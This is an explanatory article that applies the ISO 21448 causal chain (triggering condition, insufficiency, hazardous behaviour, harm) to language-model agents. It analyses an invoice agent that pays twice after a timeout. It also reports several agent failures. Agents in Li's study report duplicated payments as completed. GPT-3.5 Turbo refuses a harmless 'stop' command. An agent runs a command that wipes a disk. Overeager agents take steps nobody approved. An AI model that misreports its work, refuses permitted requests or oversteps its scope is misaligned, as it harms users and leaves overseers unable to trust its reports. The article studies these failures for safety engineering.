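# Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies: does the causal model of ISO 21448 explain language-model agent failures?

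## What chain of causes does ISO 21448 describe?

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is an international standard on the safety of cars that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the first edition in June 2022. Engineers call both the standard and its subject SOTIF. It deals with accidents in which a car causes harm even though no part has broken and its software runs as the programmers intended. In its causal model, a condition on the road activates a weakness, either in what the designers specified or in what the technology can do. The car then behaves dangerously, and somebody may get hurt.

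Language-model agents, which work towards a goal by choosing actions in a loop, can fail in a similar way. An agent can delete the wrong files or pay the wrong supplier while all the software around it runs correctly. Whether a causal model made for cars explains these failures depends on what its terms mean, and several have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use.

### Harm without a breakdown

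Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, when work on SOTIF began. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of that series, limits it to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. According to the definitions collected in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. A broken wire or a software bug can cause it. ISO 26262 does not examine the design intent and, according to the introduction to ISO 21448, "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

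That assumption becomes doubtful once a car has to interpret a scene. ISO says a system free of faults can still go wrong, for example when the function fails to perceive its environment correctly, copes badly with variations in sensor input or weather, or has a decision algorithm that behaves in ways people did not expect. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. For example, a camera with no defect can still miss a pedestrian against a low sun.

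SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies" in the intended functionality or its implementation. The intended functionality is the functionality specified for the vehicle as a whole. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match the driver's expectation, even where it carries no unreasonable risk.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in outward-looking sensors, places an amplifier's loss of gain and a crash of the sensor's firmware mainly under ISO 26262. It places airborne particles that scatter the signal and dirt on a radar's cover under ISO 21448, because in these cases an outside condition exposes a limit of the sensor. Some cases, such as calibration that drifts with age, could fall under either standard. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be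 read as systematic faults, but it keeps the two categories separate because they need different countermeasures.

### What the standard covers and leaves out

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need awareness of the situation to be safe and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. These are especially emergency systems, such as automatic braking, and driving automation from level 1, where the system assists with either steering or speed, to level 5, where it drives everywhere without a human. The standard covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The analysis includes maps, messages from roadside equipment and remote human operators when they can affect safety. It excludes airbags and stability control because engineers already have well-tried methods for them.

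ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers or to cybersecurity threats, for which ISO refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes injuries that the technology inflicts directly, such as eye damage from a laser scanner, and most hazards of fire and electric shock. Deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse, are excluded too. ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the system that checks for hands. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is in scope, however, such as when a driver misunderstands the system or trusts it too much.

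A preliminary specification of ISO 21448 came out in 2019. For the 2022 edition, ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model, and added a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. A second edition is now in preparation. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the French catalogue entry, lists it as ISO/AWI 21448, the future replacement for the 2022 text, at stage 20.00, which marks a newly registered project. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's project page, dates the start to 14 October 2025 and names the same working group that prepared the first edition. The catalogue's scope statement still repeats the 2022 wording, including the exclusions, and the 2022 definitions remain current.

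### From the triggering condition to the output insufficiency

The chain in ISO 21448 begins with a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car's automated emergency braking misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds" (ISO leaves the numbers open). Nothing in the car has failed in the sense of ISO 26262.

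In this vocabulary, a scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that connect them and the goals and values that apply, such as "staying between the lane markings". Each scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. It can also include the state of the car, such as its tyre pressure, so a triggering condition can come from the vehicle itself.

In ISO 21448, the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, not the road sign alone. Cars pass thousands of signs without braking, so an engineer who wants to reproduce the event has to find out what was different in this case. It may have been the angle, the light, a reflection, or some combination.

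The circumstance causes harm only because the system has a weakness. In the braking system, ISO identifies the weakness as inaccurate perception or misclassification by the algorithm. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO gives the example of a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its specification for following distance is incomplete. Another is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes in the same way, such as limited computing power, a short sensor range or weak actuation.

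As a rough test, the insufficiency lies in the specification if a system that met it perfectly would still have behaved dangerously, and in the system's performance if it would not. The phantom braking is a performance insufficiency, assuming that the designers specified braking for vehicles and not for signs, because a system that met that specification would not have braked. In a note, ISO also includes in the specification any requirements that engineers derive later from safety analyses or from assumptions about neighbouring systems, even if a company files them under another name.

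The definitions of both kinds of insufficiency include causation, so a short sensor range that never contributes to anything dangerous doesn't count as one. Until someone has established the contribution, ISO 21448 uses the terms *potential* functional insufficiency and *potential* triggering condition. Clause 7 of the standard covers how engineers search for such conditions. Without the qualifier, anybody could point at an odd feature of an accident and call it the trigger.

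Activating an insufficiency of the vehicle as a whole results directly in hazardous behaviour. Activating an insufficiency of one element first results in an output insufficiency, meaning that the element delivers an inadequate output to the rest of the system. *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a refinement of the SOTIF model by Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) of the University of Waterloo and the car supplier Denso, describes an element as one or more hardware parts and software units. Its example of a vehicle-level insufficiency is a specified braking level too weak for the situation. Its example for an element is an object detector whose designers chose a range unsuited to the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is specified to function. In the road-sign case, the output insufficiency is the false report of a vehicle, which occurs before the car has done anything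 in response.

Whether a bad output has further effects depends on the rest of the design. ISO 21448 calls an element's insufficiency single-point if, once triggered, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. For example, a camera that confuses signs with vehicles has a single-point insufficiency in a car that brakes based on the camera alone. In a car that brakes only when the radar agrees, the same insufficiency is multiple-point, because the radar must also be wrong. The classification can therefore change when someone adds or removes a cross-check elsewhere in the design.

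### From hazardous behaviour to harm

The standard's vocabulary is least clear for hazardous behaviour, the central link in the chain. Clause 3, which holds the definitions, has no entry for it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that this makes the explanation circular. The standard's figures imply that hazardous behaviour is behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that results from functional insufficiencies under a triggering condition, but the standard defines hazard, functional insufficiency and triggering condition in terms of hazardous behaviour.

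Engineers can avoid this problem by deciding from outside the chain which behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO provides for this with acceptance criteria, which define the absence of unreasonable risk for a given function. These criteria can include physical parameters that mark where a behaviour becomes hazardous. For a lane-keeping system, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with the push of a side wind, which drivers are known to handle. The causal model cannot supply such a limit by itself, so anyone who applies it to another kind of system has to get one from elsewhere.

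A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. ISO took this definition from ISO 26262 and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so that it also covers cars that have not malfunctioned. For unintended hard braking, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list the hazard as another vehicle hitting the car from behind.

Whether the hazard leads to harm depends on the surroundings. On an empty highway, the phantom braking does little harm. With a lorry close behind, it becomes a hazardous event, which ISO 26262 defines as the combination of a hazard and an operational situation, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 21448 has no entry of its own for "hazardous event" either. Its cross-references lead to "event", defined as an occurrence at a point in time, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* counts the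 term as ambiguous. The ISO 26262 definition is more useful because it separates the car's behaviour from the circumstances that make that behaviour dangerous.

Even then, the lorry driver may avert the accident by braking in time, or the driver of the braking car may do so by overriding the system with the accelerator. ISO treats the failure to gain control as a contributing factor in the harm and calls only the hazard a "source" of harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the definition of harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and notes that damage to property, including the car, does not count. Under a literal reading of this definition, an agent that wipes a company's accounts has not caused harm.

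### Misuse, and conditions that build up

Human misuse enters the chain at two places, depending on its effect. Direct misuse can start hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition, or as part of one. In the standard's example, a driver switches on a highway function in a town, where the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or the accident worse, but cannot cause the behaviour. For example, a driver falls asleep although the assistant requires constant supervision, or a passenger takes off the seat belt while the car drives itself.

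Indirect misuse adds a second chain of causes to the model. ISO's example is a car with partial automation and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, some condition must stop the camera from detecting this in time, and another condition must send the car along a wrong trajectory. The car therefore has two functional insufficiencies, each with its own trigger. Only the one behind the wrong trajectory produces hazardous behaviour. The other produces what ISO calls an inability to prevent or detect and mitigate the misuse. This is why the full definitions of a triggering condition and of both kinds of insufficiency always name two possible results. For a system under human supervision, it also means that the analysis covers a weak safeguard as well as the error it should have caught.

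A safeguard does not change how the user's misuse is classified. The sleeping driver commits indirect misuse whether or not the camera triggers an alarm, and the driver who activates a system outside its ODD commits direct misuse even if the car could have prevented it.

According to a note to the definition, multiple conditions can occur gradually and together lead to hazardous behaviour, so a trigger need not be a single moment. For example, dusk may fall, spray collect on the lens and traffic thicken until the car can no longer perceive its surroundings well enough. None of these conditions would have sufficed alone, and no single moment stands out in the recording. The note gives no method for analysing such cases, so an analyst still has to decide which conditions belong to the trigger and which were merely present.

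### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas: area 1 is known and not hazardous, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and not hazardous. SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. For area 2, engineers can test the listed scenarios and change the design. They can't list the scenarios in area 3, so the evidence there has to be statistical. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the requirement: testing must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. One of ISO's example targets is an endurance run of a set number of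 hours without hazardous behaviour. After release, manufacturers have to keep monitoring the cars in use, and this moves some scenarios from area 3 to area 2 when something goes wrong.

### When an error becomes hazardous

The ISO 21448 model links an element's bad output to the car's behaviour, but leaves open how bad the output must be, or for how long. Czarnecki and Kuwajima fill this gap with STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. Their example is an object detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame. This error may have no consequence, because the detector finds the obstacle in the next frame and the car brakes a little harder. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, it eventually becomes too late to brake. STEAM therefore treats a sequence of errors as the cause. A hazardous error pattern describes the size and timing of the error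 sequences that lead to hazardous behaviour, and a hazardous behaviour pattern does the same for the whole car's departures from its intended behaviour.

A braking example shows how sharp the boundary can be. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It is supposed to stop 5 metres short by braking at 1 m/s², and it can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima interrupt the braking, and during each interruption the car accelerates at 1 m/s² up to its top speed of 15 m/s. They find that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds never lead to a collision, whenever they occur during the approach.

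A short calculation reproduces the figure. They state as a theorem that one unbroken interruption can always do at least as much damage as several separate ones, so a single one of length $\tau$ is enough to consider. Let it begin when the car has slowed to speed $v$. The car is then $v^2/2 + 5$ metres from the obstacle. It covers $v\tau + \tau^2/2$ metres during the interruption, comes out of it at speed $v + \tau$, and needs $(v+\tau)^2/16$ metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the obstacle when

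$$\frac{v^2}{2} + 5 - v\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{2} = \frac{(v+\tau)^2}{16}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 7v^2 - 18\tau v - 9\tau^2 + 80 = 0.$$

This equation has a solution for $v$ only if $576\,\tau^2 \ge 2240$, which gives $\tau \ge 1.97$ seconds. The worst moment for an error is at $v = 9\tau/7$, about 2.5 metres per second, when the car has almost stopped. At the start of the approach, the car can fail to detect the obstacle for about 6.9 seconds and still stop in time. A three-second error may therefore be harmless or cause a crash, depending on when it occurs, and the detector's average error rate does not show which.

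Longer interruptions allow worse crashes. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds, placed at the worst moment, ends in an impact at 6 metres per second, the same speed that Czarnecki and Kuwajima get from two less damaging interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. Above 3.57 seconds in total, the crash can reach the highest of the four severity classes. These numbers come from one simplified scenario with a stationary obstacle and an idealised braking rule, so they do not transfer to other situations, but the method does. It works back from the crash to the behaviour that produces it, and from there to the errors that each element may commit.

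STEAM also sorts a scenario's conditions by whether they affect the input (everything the driving system receives from sensors, messages and maps), whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm, or both. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but has no effect on how severe a collision is. Road friction affects braking distance, but the camera does not register it. The obstacle's presence affects both the input and the harm. The analysis can omit conditions that affect neither. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that a triggering condition must affect the input, because otherwise it could not set off an error, though many conditions that affect the input trigger nothing. Sorting conditions this way helps prevent the common mistake of treating whatever made an accident severe as its trigger.

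A perception error is a departure from the truth about the scene. Planning has no such truth, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose judging a plan by its quality or by its distance from a desired policy. Cars do a good deal of perceiving before they plan, but planning is a larger share of what language-model agents do, because much of their output is decisions about what to do next.

### What a language-model agent is

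A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it is given. On its own it only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software called the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. The context is the text and images the model receives as input at a given step. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a database query or a payment.

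Suppose an employee asks an agent to settle an invoice. The model issues a tool call to search the company's email, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then looks up the supplier's bank details, compares the amounts, orders the payment and reports back. One complete attempt is called a run, and it may take three steps or several hundred. At each step the agent acts on whatever has reached its context, which may include a vague request, a garbled search result, details of a bank account the supplier has since closed, or a payment form that looks different from last week's.

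## What plays each part of the chain in a language-model agent?

Like a self-driving car, a language-model agent takes in information, chooses what to do and acts on the choice. ISO describes a driving system with the same three stages, which it calls the sense-plan-act model, and asks engineers to verify sensing, planning and actuation separately. Most other terms in ISO 21448 name a role in the chain of causes, and something in an agent fills nearly every role, though the fit varies.

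| Term in ISO 21448 | Counterpart in a language-model agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle level | Actions that take effect in the world, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file | Loose: the analyst has to draw the boundary |
| Element | The model, the harness, each tool, the memory (notes kept between runs) and any monitor (separate software that checks or blocks actions) | Close for ordinary software, loose for the model |
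| Sensing | Reading text, tool results and screens | Loose: the text mixes facts with instructions |
| Planning | The model's choice of the next tool call | Loose: the same network reads and chooses |
| Actuation | The harness running the tool call | Close |
| Driver | The user who sets the task, or the approver who confirms an action | Loose: often two people, and neither watches all the time |
| Intended functionality | What the developer's instructions, the agent's permissions and the user's request together specify | Loose: part of the specification arrives with each task |
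| ODD | The tasks, tools and accounts for which the developer specifies the agent | Loose: a general-purpose agent may have none |
| Scene | The state of the agent, its tools, the accounts and the people at one moment | Close |
| Scenario | The sequence of scenes in a run, with the actions, events and goals that link them | Close |
| Direct misuse | Giving the agent a task outside its specified use | Close |
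| Indirect misuse | Approving actions without reading them | Loose: approval comes before the effect |
| Harm | Loss of money, data or privacy, as well as injury | Needs a wider definition |

### Where the pairings are loose

A car's behaviour is its movement, but an agent's behaviour is less easy to locate. Many of an agent's outputs, such as an email search, change nothing outside it, while a payment does. An unsent draft or a note stored for the agent's next run falls in between. One workable rule is to place an action at the vehicle level when it changes something that other people or systems rely on. Under this rule, a wrong note in the agent's own memory is an output insufficiency, and hazardous behaviour occurs only when a later run acts on it. A plain-text answer is harder to place because it has no effect until the user follows it.

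The word "element" suits the harness and the tools, which are ordinary programs with their own specifications, but the model is a different sort of part. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company building on a bought-in model controls neither its training data nor the decisions made in training, and that the developer did not build the model for that company's purpose. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, concludes that failures often come from the way the planner, memory, tools and users work together, so tests of single parts miss them. This conclusion is the review's own synthesis, not a count from the papers. ISO 21448 can represent some of these failures as multiple-point insufficiencies, but the analyst still has to name a weakness in each element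 involved.

Sensing and planning are hard to separate in an agent. ISO notes that the scene a car perceives is an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of the real one. An agent's context is its version of that perceived scene. Engineers can compare the list of obstacles from a car's object detector with what was on the road, but a language model can choose its next action from the context without producing such a list. So when an agent makes a wrong payment, an analyst often can't tell whether the model misread the invoice or read it correctly and chose badly.

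Text also differs from a camera image because any sentence in it may look like an order. Road signs give orders too, but designers can list the signs a car must obey, while nobody can list every sentence that might appear in an email. If somebody plants a sentence that looks like an order to steer the agent, that is an attack, which ISO 21448 leaves to the cybersecurity standard.

The driver's role is split between a user, who may set a task and walk away, and an approver, who sees one proposed action and perhaps a short summary of the reasons for it. At level 2 of driving automation, the driver monitors the road continuously and corrects the car while it is moving. An agent can wait for an hour before it makes a payment, but a completed payment may be impossible to correct. If the payment is the hazardous behaviour, a careless approval cannot count as indirect misuse, because it helps cause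 the payment and indirect misuse by definition does not contribute to the hazardous behaviour. The simplest fix is to treat the wrong payment order the agent proposes as the hazardous behaviour whenever an approver has to confirm it. The approver then has the same job as the driver, which is to control a hazard that the system has created.

The specification is another weak point. Software requirements usually describe inputs and outputs, but Mirto and colleagues note that goals for agents, such as "escalate appropriately", are partial, depend on circumstances and extend over time. The wider definition of harm also creates a problem. In a note on the values that can belong to a scenario, ISO gives the example of putting pedestrians' safety above avoiding monetary damage, so the standard treats money as something to trade against safety. For an agent that handles payments, losing money is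 the harm, and the company using the agent has to decide how much loss is unreasonable.

### The chain record

A chain record describes one failure in seven fixed entries. ISO 21448 does not include this record format, but the entries use its terms and follow its causal order.

The first entry is the intended behaviour, which ISO defines as what the developer considers normal functioning, given the limits of the components and technology. The analyst should take it from the specification, not from the user's disappointment. If the specification doesn't cover the case, the entry should record that gap, because the gap may be the insufficiency.

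The triggering condition comes next, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. "The bank was slow" is too vague, but a tester can reproduce a delay longer than the tool's time limit. The third entry is the element and its insufficiency, classed as one of specification or of performance. The output insufficiency is what that element then passed on, preferably as it appears in the log.

Hazardous behaviour is the action at the vehicle level. The sixth entry gives the condition under which harm follows. The last entry records who could have stopped the harm, when, and with what information. Any entry can be "none" or "unknown".

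### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company pays all its suppliers using an invoice agent like the one described earlier, built from ordinary parts. The agent takes the bank details from a register and orders payments through a tool connected to the bank. For currencies that the tool does not support, it fills in a form on the bank's website. It keeps notes on suppliers from one run to the next. A clerk must approve any payment above €5,000. The company's instructions tell the agent to pay every valid invoice once, in full, by its due date.

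A printer's invoice for €3,200 arrives. The agent orders the payment, and after thirty seconds the tool reports a timeout, although the bank is still processing the order. The agent checks the list of recent payments, finds nothing and orders the payment again. A minute later the first order also goes through. The agent reports the invoice as paid.

| Entry | Record for the printer's invoice |
|---|---|
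| Intended behaviour | Pay the €3,200 once, by the due date |
| Triggering condition | The bank needs longer to complete the order than the tool waits, and the list of payments does not yet show it when the agent looks |
| Element and its insufficiency | Payment tool; insufficiency of specification: a repeated order carries nothing that identifies it as the same payment |
| Output insufficiency | The tool reports a timeout for an order still in progress, then accepts the second order as a new payment |
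| Hazardous behaviour | The company pays €3,200 twice |
| Condition under which harm follows | The printer goes bankrupt before returning the money, or the account runs too low to cover wages |
| Chance for a person to intervene | None beforehand, because the sum is below the clerk's limit; afterwards the clerk could spot the second payment on the bank statement |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) supports blaming the tool for the second payment, even though the model ordered it. Jiapeng Li of Microsoft built a simulation of six services, including billing and email, in which requests can time out, arrive late or take effect twice. A ledger records every action that took effect, so it shows duplicates whatever the agent reports. Li ran 25,930 attempts with nine models, three production harnesses and a minimal one, and changed the tools' rules separately from the rest of the setup.

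Li found that the element that matters depends on the kind of timeout. In some attempts, the service had carried out the request but its answer got lost, so an immediate check could reveal what had happened. In these cases, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of attempts, and weaker models did so in 18%. In other attempts, the request was still in progress, as at the invented bank, so the check found nothing. The same frontier models then duplicated the action in 56% of attempts.

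Careful checking cannot solve the second case. After a timeout, the request may be lost for good or may take effect later, and until it takes effect, every check gives the same result either way. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must at some point send it again, so it will also send it again when the original is merely late, if the delay is long enough. Only a known upper limit on the delay would help, because the agent could then wait that long before checking.

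Idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, do reduce duplicates. When every service accepted them, agents attached them in 98% of attempts, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. By the rough test, the payment tool has an insufficiency of specification, because the company can still pay twice even when the tool meets its specification.

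If the bank had completed the first order at once and shown it in the list, and the model had paid again without looking, an analyst would record a performance insufficiency in the model, although the company's loss would be the same. Even in the original case, the company's instructions are a second candidate for an insufficiency, because they tell the agent to pay once but not what to do when it cannot find out whether it has paid. In Li's simulation, agents can ask an operator who sees what really happened and replies after fifteen simulated minutes. An analyst who thinks the invoice agent should have had this option would also record an insufficiency in the instructions.

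The harness mattered little in the experiment, except that the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when software between the model and the service silently resent failed requests. The last entry of the record also matches Li's results, in which the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts with a duplicate. A clerk who relies on such reports has no reason to look at the bank statement. Li injected the failures deliberately, so the percentages describe how agents respond to a timeout, not how often timeouts occur. The invoice agent's trigger remains a potential one until somebody shows that a faster answer from the bank prevents the second payment.

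### Language models that control a car

No published work appears to map the whole causal model of ISO 21448 onto language-model agents. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, come closest. They examine language models that turn a driver's spoken wishes into commands for a car. They use ISO 21448 to address delay and ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, to address value alignment, which is whether the model does what people want.

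Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes what the driver says. A language model receives the transcript with a prompt written for the type of road, and selects a script that operates the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop's microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, and repeated them for four models. They switched off Talk2Drive's memory of earlier runs so that each model started under the same conditions. They compared the models with a simple keyword rule from the repository.

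| Model | Mean response time | Longest response time | Scripts matching the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

The times are measured from the speech to the chosen script, except for Gemini's mean. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 55 metres in the 1.8 seconds the fastest system needs on average, and more than three kilometres in the longest delay. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for this job. They dropped a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow to test.

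A delay of a few seconds is tolerable when a passenger wants a gentler ride, but much less so when a driver wants the car to stop. According to *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language models in driving, Talk2Drive's model originally changed settings such as the target speed, while separate driving software did the steering.

Feakins and colleagues stress that agreement with the keyword rule is not a measure of correctness. For "Please speed up", the rule selects a change to the left lane. All four models did the same, so they count as matching, although the driver had not asked for a lane change. A mismatch may mean that the model's choice fit the driver's request better than the rule's choice did.

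Single cases show the chain more clearly. In the Claude run, the recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a lane change to the left. The empty transcript is the recogniser's output insufficiency, and it became dangerous only because the model chose a manoeuvre without receiving a command. Both elements contributed, so the recogniser's weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency.

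At the intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" with an apology that it could not assist, while the other three models selected the script for stopping. Feakins and colleagues class the refusal as a failure of value alignment, but most of a chain record can still be filled in. The intended behaviour is to stop, the output insufficiency is a sentence where the car needs a script, and the hazardous behaviour would be driving on. The insufficiency could lie in the model, which refuses a harmless request, or in the specification of the surrounding software, if it has no response to an answer that is not a script. The triggering condition is the hardest entry to fill in, because the same wording did not make the other models refuse, and one reported attempt cannot show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would refuse again. It was also the oldest of the four models, included because it was Talk2Drive's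 default.

Feakins and colleagues scored the chosen scripts, not a car's movements, and they present the results as proof that such failures exist, without estimating their frequency. In ISO 21448's terms, they found potential functional insufficiencies. The long delays also have no identified triggering condition yet, because the published figures don't show why one answer took 105 seconds and another only a few.

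### When "trigger" means the unsafe action

Research on agent safety sometimes uses the same words for other links of the chain. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's failure in terms of an outcome, a trigger and a scenario. The outcome is irreversible harm, such as a privacy leak or a financial loss. The trigger is the agent's unsafe action. The scenario is the user's instruction together with the history of the agent's actions and their results. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clean up the system, and the trigger is the command the agent runs, which deletes everything on the disk.

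ISO 21448 would call the deletion hazardous behaviour. Its triggering condition would be in the scenario, probably the vague request combined with some state of the computer. A reader who assumes "trigger" means the same thing in both vocabularies would put the deletion at the start of the chain, when it comes near the end. Some of the scenarios also fall outside the standard, because Zhou and colleagues allow malicious user instructions.

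The bigger difference is that *SafeAgent* has no entry for an insufficiency. Zhou and colleagues don't need one to train the model to act safely. They generate risky scenarios automatically, have a second model criticise the unsafe actions, and train the agent's model on the corrected ones. On 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks with tools, this training raised the share that the open model GLM-9B handled safely from 36% to 78%. Adding safety requirements to the prompt raised it only to 38%. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of which actions were safe.

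The gain from training could come from better capability, a fuller specification or both, because the training examples showed the model in detail which actions count as safe and the prompt did not. So the fact that stating the requirements barely helped does not prove that the weakness was one of performance. The three terms also leave out anything that never reached the agent. If the printer had closed its bank account and nobody had told the company, that fact would be part of the scene in ISO 21448, but not of a scenario made up of the instruction and the history.

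### Agents as analysts, and other hazard methods

Much of the work that combines SOTIF and agents uses the agents to study other machines. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a laptop and invents difficult situations for autonomous systems such as robots. A second language model criticises each scenario, a simulator tests the improved version, and the agent uses the results to write the next scenario. Grouping the results then points to weaknesses in the robot and the conditions that trigger them. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), agents search safety standards for passages used to derive a vehicle's requirements. In both cases the vehicle or robot has the functional insufficiency under study, and the agent is a tool for finding it.

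Other researchers also treat agents themselves as hazards, but start from a different theory. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. It identifies hazards in an agent's workflow and turns them into enforceable rules on which data may flow where and in what order the agent may call its tools. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) also draws on STPA and compares the weaknesses of agents with known kinds of human error. An STPA analyst would ask when the command "pay" is unsafe, and would find the double payment that way without first naming an insufficiency. The two approaches are compatible, and ISO 21448 lists the STPA handbook in its bibliography.

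The car industry has still not settled how much of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 applies to systems built on language models. Ramesh (2025), a General Motors researcher giving his own views, raises the question in his talk *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*. He sees two ways forward, which are to "hide behind the human" by making a person fully responsible, or to verify the model's outputs while the system runs. For the invoice agent, the first would mean sending every payment to the clerk, who can do little if she sees only a report that the invoice is paid. The second would add a monitor to the list of elements, and the monitor would need a specification too. Even for systems inside the car, *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) finds that the standards leave open how engineers should expose and audit ambiguity in language.

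## Is an ambiguous instruction a triggering condition or a gap in the specification?

A car's designers decide what its functions should do before anybody drives it. The company that runs the invoice agent also writes standing instructions, but the agent receives much of its job later, in requests such as "pay the usual suppliers". Such a request is an input to the agent, as a camera image is to a car's software, but it is also part of the specification because it determines which payments are correct. If the agent then pays the wrong firm, an analyst could enter the request in the chain record either as the condition that triggered the failure or as the weakness behind it.

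The definitions in ISO 21448 allow both answers. In a note, ISO calls the goals that form part of a scenario "conditional parameters" of the intended functionality. This overlap between scenario and specification causes little trouble in a car. A driver who sets the cruise control to 110 km/h also supplies a parameter while driving, but the designers chose the permitted range, and the number has only one meaning. An agent's user can supply any sentence, and nobody has checked in advance what each one would specify.

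### Three readings and their remedies

If the vague sentence is a triggering condition, the functional insufficiency it activates is the model's tendency to guess when it should ask. Users will keep writing such sentences, so the system has to cope with them. The developer can train the model to ask, give it a tool for asking, or block payments to anyone the request did not name. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 includes "handing over authority" among its countermeasures, and asking the user is probably an agent's closest equivalent.

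Alternatively, the sentence is an incomplete specification. Something else then has to trigger the failure, because a gap does no harm until the situation makes it matter. If only one supplier has an open invoice, "the usual suppliers" is precise enough. If six do and the employee meant four of them, the gap affects who gets paid. A partial remedy is a fuller instruction, such as a form on which the employee ticks the suppliers. But according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope. It can complete the task and still cause damage through steps that serve the goal but that the user never approved, and no user could list all such steps beforehand.

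The request may also be direct misuse, if the developer intended the agent only for requests that name a supplier. An employee who assumes the agent knows what "usual" means is trusting it too much, and the developer would then improve the user guidance or make the interface reject the request. But this reading is weak for an agent built to take requests in ordinary language, because vague requests are part of its intended use. Even when a vague request does count as misuse, it goes into the same entry of the chain record as any other vague request.

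### Changing the agent, then the instruction

This leaves either a weakness in the agent or a weakness in the instruction. The rough test used so far does not clearly settle which, because an ambiguous instruction leaves open what would meet the specification. An agent that pays all six suppliers has followed "pay the usual suppliers" on one reading but not on another.

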